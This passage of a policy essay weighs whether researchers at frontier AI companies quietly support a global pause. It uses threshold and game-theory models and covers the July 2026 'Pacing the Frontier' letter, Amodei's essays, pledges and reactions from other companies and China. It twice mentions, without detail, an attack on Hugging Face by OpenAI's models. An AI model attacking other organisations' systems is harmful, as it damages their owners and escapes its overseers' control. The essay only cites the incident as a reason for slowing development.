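These studies are about the general public, while the argument about a pause mostly concerns experts and politicians. Sparkman and colleagues cite an older finding that may be the most relevant, in which many US congressional staffers underestimated their own district's support for limits on carbon pollution. Legislators could make a similar mistake about AI. They can read the polls showing support for a pause, but voters who expect companies to build superhuman AI anyway have little reason to write to them asking for a pause.

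### Whether the hidden support exists

The self-fulfilling argument requires people who privately support a pause, an audience that would respond if they said so, and obstacles that would weaken once everyone expected others to cooperate.

Some hidden or conditional support clearly exists. After Bagiński and Buteau's appeal, several people at frontier companies said publicly that they wanted some way to stop or slow the race. The Anthropic employee described something very like a threshold. They would probably quit if they thought large fractions of people at other companies felt the same way and would act on it. They didn't think so, so they were still working on capabilities at Anthropic because they wanted it to have more influence than its rivals.

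But others used the occasion to disagree. One OpenAI employee felt good about advancing the company's technology and opposed a pause, partly because chips would accumulate while it lasted. This employee would support only a pre-agreed ban on dangerous superintelligence. Another participant supported OpenAI staff's right to call for a ban but didn't want one. Nanda also objected to a ban for reasons beyond its feasibility. These people weren't hiding support for a pause, and hearing from more supporters wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

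A reader had made this point to Leahy and Alfour two years earlier. The reader asked whether most people at the funders and safety teams the two had criticised really thought AI progress should stop, and warned that if they didn't, campaigners would end up accusing honest opponents of dishonesty.

Silence can't settle the question, because people would be silent under either explanation. In Granovetter's second group, 99 people want to speak but stay silent, and an observer couldn't tell them from people who don't want to speak. Campaigners can fairly say that silence doesn't prove opposition, but they need other evidence before they assume that silent people agree with them. The 2026 letter on pacing shows only that many insiders want the option of a slowdown.

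People can also hide their opposition to a cause. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* used list experiments in Germany and the United States, and its results suggest that some sceptics don't admit their views in ordinary surveys. In a list experiment, some participants see several harmless statements and others see the same statements plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many they agree with, so nobody has to admit to the sensitive view, and researchers estimate how many people hold it by comparing the two groups' averages. If people in AI safety circles feel that they ought to favour a pause, private support there could be lower than stated support.

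### Whether a dozen researchers would matter

Nanda doubted that a few more safety researchers would change much. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was already warning the public, and the companies' chief executives were not asking governments to stop them. Even if half of all safety staff at the companies demanded a shutdown, Nanda expected the other half to disagree, so politicians would still get a mixed message. He also worried that executives would see safety researchers as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them.

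Nate Soares, who has long called for a ban, agreed that it might be hard to find 50 employees willing to speak. But he thought even 12 respected people at one company could make the idea easier to discuss there, and might eventually allow the company's head to voice it too. He saw a huge difference between a company that says its work is risky and one that begs governments to stop everybody, including itself. Several elected officials had told him they noticed that the second message was missing.

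The threshold model helps explain why neither man could prove the other wrong. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, and 50 of them will never call for a ban because they oppose it. The other 50 would each speak if ten colleagues had already done so. Nobody speaks at first, but if 12 supporters volunteer, the other 38 will join them. If each supporter needs 20 colleagues instead of ten, the other 38 will stay silent. The two cases look identical until some supporters speak. Even if all 50 speak, half the researchers still disagree, which is the mixed message that Nanda predicted.

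Nanda was more sympathetic to changing opinion inside a company, but thought an internal memo would be safer than public statements. A memo might persuade colleagues just as well, but it wouldn't reach politicians or let supporters at one company know about those at another.

The participant who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind argued that politicians and executives mostly watch each other, so a few principled people can change what everyone treats as acceptable. As evidence, this person cited Washington, where a sudden change in opinion after the launch of ChatGPT overrode years of quiet influence. Someone replied that ChatGPT was a product anyone could try, so the change showed that people respond to visible evidence of what AI can do, and was weak evidence that brave individuals can change opinion. The change would have been better evidence for speaking out if it had followed from the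 open letters of 2023.

That reply is convincing, and the events of 2026 raise the same difficulty. The employees' letter and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models both came in July, so it is hard to tell how much either contributed to the later interest in a slowdown.

The heads of the companies provide a more direct test. In 2022 Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would be enough for a decent slowdown. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asked what was stopping the lab leaders Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, all of whom had said that AI posed a huge risk, from pausing together. She thought that if they decided to do so, they could probably win over the other people they needed, work out how to check compliance and even find a way to approach China's leader.

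By September 2026 Altman and Amodei had both publicly supported a coordinated slowdown. Other company heads disagreed, and no binding pause had followed by December. Three months is too short to show that such support achieves nothing, but the delay suggests that a pause requires more than the support of a couple of company heads.

### Rivalry and mistrust between countries

An arms race looks like an obstacle that speaking out can't remove. If a country gains by building powerful AI whatever its rival does, it will build even when it knows that the rival would prefer to stop. Grace questioned whether AI is really like this. In one of her models, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each player ten units. One player's expected results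 are:

| | Rival holds off | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold off | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

In this model, each player does better by doing what the rival does, whether that is building or holding off. Two players can both hold off if they expect restraint from each other but will race if they expect a race, so their expectations are the obstacle to a pause.

The result depends on p, the chance of disaster. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is below zero only when p is more than 45%. If the rival is building, a player who also builds gets −1 − 10p, which is better than the −10 from not building until p reaches 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other. Below 45%, each should build regardless of what the other does, and above 90%, neither should build.

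Grace acknowledged that she had made up the numbers and that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of AI research. If each player loses 100 units in a disaster instead of ten, copying is best when the risk is between about 8% and 90%. Many people who worry about AI would put the risk in that range. But the decision depends on what governments believe. If leaders in Washington and Beijing each put the risk at 2%, they should race in this model, even if each knows that thousands of the other's researchers want a pause. Those researchers could change the result by persuading leaders that the danger is greater, which is different from showing that many people support a pause.

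Mistrust is harder to reduce by talking. In the game with a 50% risk, suppose a government thinks there is a chance c that its rival will promise to stop and then build in secret. Holding off is worth −10c and building is worth −1 − 5c, so holding off is better only if c is below 20%. Public statements by American researchers might convince Beijing that many Americans want a pause, but they couldn't show what was happening inside a particular data centre. Checking that requires inspections and chip tracking.

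Even so, governments are unlikely to spend much on tools for verifying an agreement that they think nobody wants. Support from experts could help get these tools built, but it can't guarantee that they will work or that either country's military will admit inspectors.

Grace also pointed out that countries sometimes show restraint without a treaty. Almost everyone avoids eating sand because they can see it would be bad for them. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, although either might give them an advantage, and China imprisoned someone who edited babies' genes. If leaders thought advanced AI would almost certainly kill their citizens, they might avoid it for similar reasons. But AI makes money at every stage before it becomes dangerous, so a government that fears superintelligence may still want the next model.

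### What speaking out could reveal

A public call for people to speak out can backfire if few respond. While researchers are silent, a politician may suspect that many of them want a ban. Suppose a company has 200 safety researchers and the politician thinks that either 10% or 60% of them want one. If an open call attracts only 12 signatures, the politician will think 10% is more likely. The true figure could still be 60%, because another 108 supporters might each be waiting for 20 colleagues to sign first. The failed call would then have made a pause look less popular than silence did.

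The reply might also be right. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred required guardrails to a ban. If experts answered the same way, an honest count could show that most of them prefer ordinary regulation to a pause. Politicians would then be better informed, but campaigners could no longer benefit from uncertainty about how many experts support a pause.

One participant warned Bagiński and Buteau that if safety researchers adopted a norm of taking a public stance, peer pressure would soon push some of them to say things more extreme than they believed. Bagiński and Buteau replied that they had never meant to make anyone publicly support something they didn't believe. But they had asked the community to distrust employees who stayed quiet, which gives those employees a reason to speak whether or not they agree.

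Kuran's model predicts this kind of false support too. As the Shah weakened, many of his supporters switched to Khomeini, and some must have done so without changing their private views. If researchers called for a pause mainly to keep their friends' respect, politicians would be right to discount what they said. An anonymous survey of safety staff would avoid both this pressure and the fear of going first. It would give a better estimate of how many of them support a pause, though politicians might find it less persuasive than a list of respected names.

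## Public statements that support a pause without campaigning for one

People who want a global pause but distrust campaigning have several options besides silence. They can say that a pause would be best if it were feasible, sign a statement backing a halt under certain conditions, ask governments to build the means to pause, promise to stop if others do, or stop first and hope others follow. Each option commits the speaker to more than the one before it, and most also face more of the objections to campaigning.

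### Saying that a pause would be best

Samuel Buteau suggested the mildest option in 2025. He was replying to the safety researcher who had signed the 2023 open letter and later thought it premature, and he largely agreed with that judgment. But he thought experts could avoid raising a false alarm by saying only that the race risks human extinction and that coordinating to stop it would be good if feasible. Such a statement doesn't say when to stop, so nobody can later complain that it came too early. His model was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Buteau thought it was probably more useful in 2025 than when it came out, since anyone trying to persuade a policymaker could still point to its signatories.

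He thought that saying coordination would be far better than racing was more an expert's job than deciding when a pause should begin. Policymakers can worry about timing on their own, but they may not know whether experts would oppose them if they raised the subject.

This formula commits the speaker only to an honest opinion. Saying it takes a few minutes and may lose the speaker the respect of some colleagues. People can say it truthfully even if they give a pause a 1% chance, would rather pause in 2030, or spend every working hour on alignment, so it avoids the objections about feasibility, timing and opportunity cost. It gives less protection against a bad pause, because a politician might remember that experts want a pause but forget that they meant a global one. Listeners who already think a pause is impossible can also fully agree and do nothing.

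### Supporting a pause on conditions

People who sign a conditional statement agree to back a halt in specified circumstances. The October 2025 superintelligence statement, for example, supports a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development would be safe.

In June 2026, Anthropic floated a conditional proposal for a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described the proposal as a simultaneous halt by well-resourced companies in several countries, with effective checks. Anthropic argued that a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

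A conditional statement like this addresses the fear that only careful developers will stop. It also requires almost no sacrifice until the condition is met, so it is hard to tell who means it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Outsiders could test that suspicion if Anthropic had specified exactly what would trigger the pause, but it gave few details.

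### Asking governments to build the means

The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asks the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." It says that AI may soon automate AI research, that society may then need more time, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The letter eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

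Signing doesn't oblige anyone to slow their own work, or to support using the tools once they exist. Signing also seemed to carry little career risk, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Yet in akrolsmir's copy of the list, made when there were 1,134 signatories, 267 had withheld their names. Some may value privacy, but others may have worried about how colleagues or employers would react to even such a mild request.

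The signatories were a small minority of their companies' staff. Mowshowitz quoted rough estimates, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. He noted that senior people were much more likely to have signed.

The letter doesn't define "pacing". The AI Futures Project took it to mean moderating when AIs above a certain capability level are developed in a given country or worldwide. By that definition, pacing could range from a short delay to a long pause. The letter also doesn't say what the limits would be, who would set them or what evidence would justify using them. It mentions systems that people can't understand or control, but not human extinction.

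Nate Soares thought the letter was progress but still too soft. He objected that its references to security measures and oversight made superintelligence sound manageable by ordinary precautions. He wanted it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with that wording, but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories.

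He was probably right, judging by signatories' comments. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, called deliberate pacing heavy-handed and possibly extreme, and warned that a poor design could do more harm than good. Danny Sawyer of Google had the same fear, but signed because he preferred a planned system to one invented in a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thought many pause proposals would put AI under the control of too few people. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted the letter's request to be much clearer.

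These are mostly worries about a bad pause, and the signatories treated them as a reason to start preparing. The letter is therefore a good answer to people who fear that campaigners will get a hasty, badly designed law. It also avoids most objections about feasibility and timing, because governments can fund research on verification before they agree to any limits.

The letter's careful wording didn't prevent misunderstanding. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) explained that the letter was not a call to stop. But a CNN report, published by ABC7 Los Angeles as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), said staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Reporters who turn a request for tools into a request to slow down could easily drop "if feasible" from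 Buteau's formula.

### Promising to stop if others do

A promise to stop work is a bigger commitment. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge for employees that would take effect only if at least N people at each of the world's frontier companies signed it. Signatories would then stop doing work that advances AI capabilities. They could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research. The proposed first step is a survey to find out whether employees would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, why.

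A website would publish the number of people who had pledged at each company but hide the companies' names. It might list 27 at one, 98 at another and 125 at a third. This would reveal some of the hidden support that the threshold model describes without exposing anyone to retaliation. However, supporters wouldn't know which figure was for their company, so they couldn't tell whether their colleagues agreed with them.

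The pledge protects signatories from stopping alone, but one reluctant company can block it. In the example above, a threshold of 50 would fail because of the company with 27, however many people signed elsewhere. This could be a serious problem, judging by the employees' letter, which early on had about 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing. If those signatures had been pledges, a threshold of 200 would have failed at Google by one person, and any threshold might have failed at xAI. The pledge would also need signatures from Chinese companies, and signing it is a much bigger commitment than signing the letter was.

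A low threshold is easier to reach but has less effect. Two hundred people are about 2% of the staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind by the LinkedIn figures, and their employers could probably replace most of them. They would matter much more if they included the people who carry out the largest training runs.

Irving objects that when companies make conditional promises to each other, nobody can be sure whether the rivals have stopped. This objection applies less strongly here because a website can count pledges, although it can't check that people keep them. Companies have found promises to pause hard to keep. According to the campaign site *Do not accept*, Anthropic once promised to pause whenever its ability to train stronger models outpaced its safety procedures. It dropped the promise in 2026, saying that a pause made no sense if rivals kept racing. A pledge to pause only if rivals did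 too would have avoided that problem, but it might never have taken effect.

### Acting first

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to taking the first step immediately, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have to check its safety practices. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law requires it. The third is for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

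Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023. The models of the time couldn't significantly deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers a great deal, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His position is close to Davidson's argument for a later pause, except that Amodei thinks the time to slow down has come.

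But Amodei doesn't support a global pause in principle. His first essay says that pacing doesn't mean halting training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason is an objection to a pause without China, so only the other two apply to a verified global pause. Campaigners therefore can't count him among those who privately want a pause but think it hopeless. He did say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

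In the sequel, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants a law that initially sets this waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

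The AI Futures Project modelled how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave these median estimates:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up as AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
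| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

The six-week delay thus postpones dangerous AI by only about 5–7% of those six weeks, mostly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly low, and all of these figures are very uncertain. The estimate also leaves out the security work that Amodei gave as the purpose of the delay. If that work prevents someone from stealing the model, the delay could be well worth having even though dangerous AI arrives at almost the same time.

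Outsiders couldn't easily tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race this close. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake delay after such a public announcement. The embedded evaluators could settle questions like this if Anthropic let them publish what they found.

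A third reader defended Anthropic's refusal to stop completely. The reader supposed that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. Suppose also that a global pause has a 90% chance of ending well, and that one will happen only if Anthropic stops first. If r is the chance that the others then agree to a pause, stopping is worthwhile only when:

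0.9r + 0.6(1 − r) > 0.8

This requires r to be above about 67%. If the other companies had a 75% chance of success, r would only have to exceed 33%. A six-week delay risks much less than a complete stop, but it also gives rivals and governments less reason to respond.

Lifland wanted Anthropic's leaders to aim for much more. He expected that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so he thought an international agreement was probably essential. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, it would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Unlike the strategy that Alexander's *Against SURA* attacks, this proposal keeps a fallback, but it would use up some of America's lead before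 reaching it.

### What other leaders and China made of it

Most other company leaders who supported Amodei committed themselves to less. Huamani reported that Musk reposted the September essay, writing "Dario is right", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body to test models. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing but didn't want a handful of companies to control it. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that competitive pressure could never justify recklessness. OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators and said it would support international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop.

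Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that each company already had the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said market forces made new laws unnecessary. Their position is incompatible with a coordinated pause, though Zuckerberg's chief scientist had signed the July letter.

Chinese reactions were mixed. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, presented the July letter as a request to build brakes before anyone needed them. According to the article, the letter differed from the 2023 appeal because people inside the leading companies had started it. The article also mentioned suspicions that companies losing their lead wanted regulators to change the rules.

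China's government was more hostile to Amodei's essay, which warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous for the world. Collins (2026), in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, reported that Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei was trying to persuade Americans that they could slow down and still stay ahead. That argument may help in Washington, but it gives Beijing good reason to suspect that pacing is a way to keep China behind. Chinese officials could more easily have welcomed a statement that simply called a mutual pause desirable.

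### Whether the statements create common knowledge or put off a decision

Some people signed the July letter to create common knowledge. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted everyone to know that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination would become possible once people in China, America and the various companies saw that the others also thought slowing down was necessary.

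The letter can establish what Schulman wanted it to establish, but not what Klingner wanted, because people could sign it without believing in a slowdown. Among the signatories, Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy said they weren't in favour of stopping. A politician who sees only the list of names learns that both want the option to slow down, but can't tell how many signatories would use it. The four companies with the most signatories were all American, so researchers in China can learn about American opinion from the letter, but it gives Americans little information about what researchers in China think.

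Mowshowitz took the number of signatures on the letter as strong evidence that support for safety was greater than people had thought. One of his readers, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that credible public signals give them cover to do more. Another reader expected the letter to fail because it was aimed at the government. This reader thought open letters from employees work when they put pressure on management. The reader also noted that the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had little political influence, even though they had built them.

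Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, accused the companies of putting off a decision they could already make. "They could just stop," he wrote. This is a reasonable challenge to the chief executives who signed, but less so to most of the other signatories, who couldn't stop their companies by themselves. In September, days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported Pachocki's view that no company could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The letter also sets no criteria for when to slow down, so its signatories can keep building more capable models for years without contradicting it.

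Preparation could nevertheless make a later campaign more effective. In the earlier example with four independent steps, each 20% likely, the chance of a pause was 0.16%. If work on inspection tools raised the chance of good verification to 30%, the chance of a pause would rise to 0.24%. Any increase in American political will would then add 50% more to the chance of a pause than it would have before. People who want to build the tools and people who want to campaign should therefore welcome each other's work, unless politicians treat the tools as a substitute for a decision.

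By December 2026 the main changes were voluntary. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry, and that the United States had set up a line for reporting AI incidents to China. The July letter probably contributed little to these changes. Amodei said that the speed at which AI was improving itself and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him to slow down, and he would have known about both without the letter.

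Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the world needed predictable pacing that others could verify. Anthropic's delay in November didn't meet that standard, because the company chose how long the delay would last and could end it at any time. The five principles for legislation in Amodei's sequel would go further, and include allowing the government to block the training of dangerous models. But the principles were still an outline, and President Trump opposed a slowdown.
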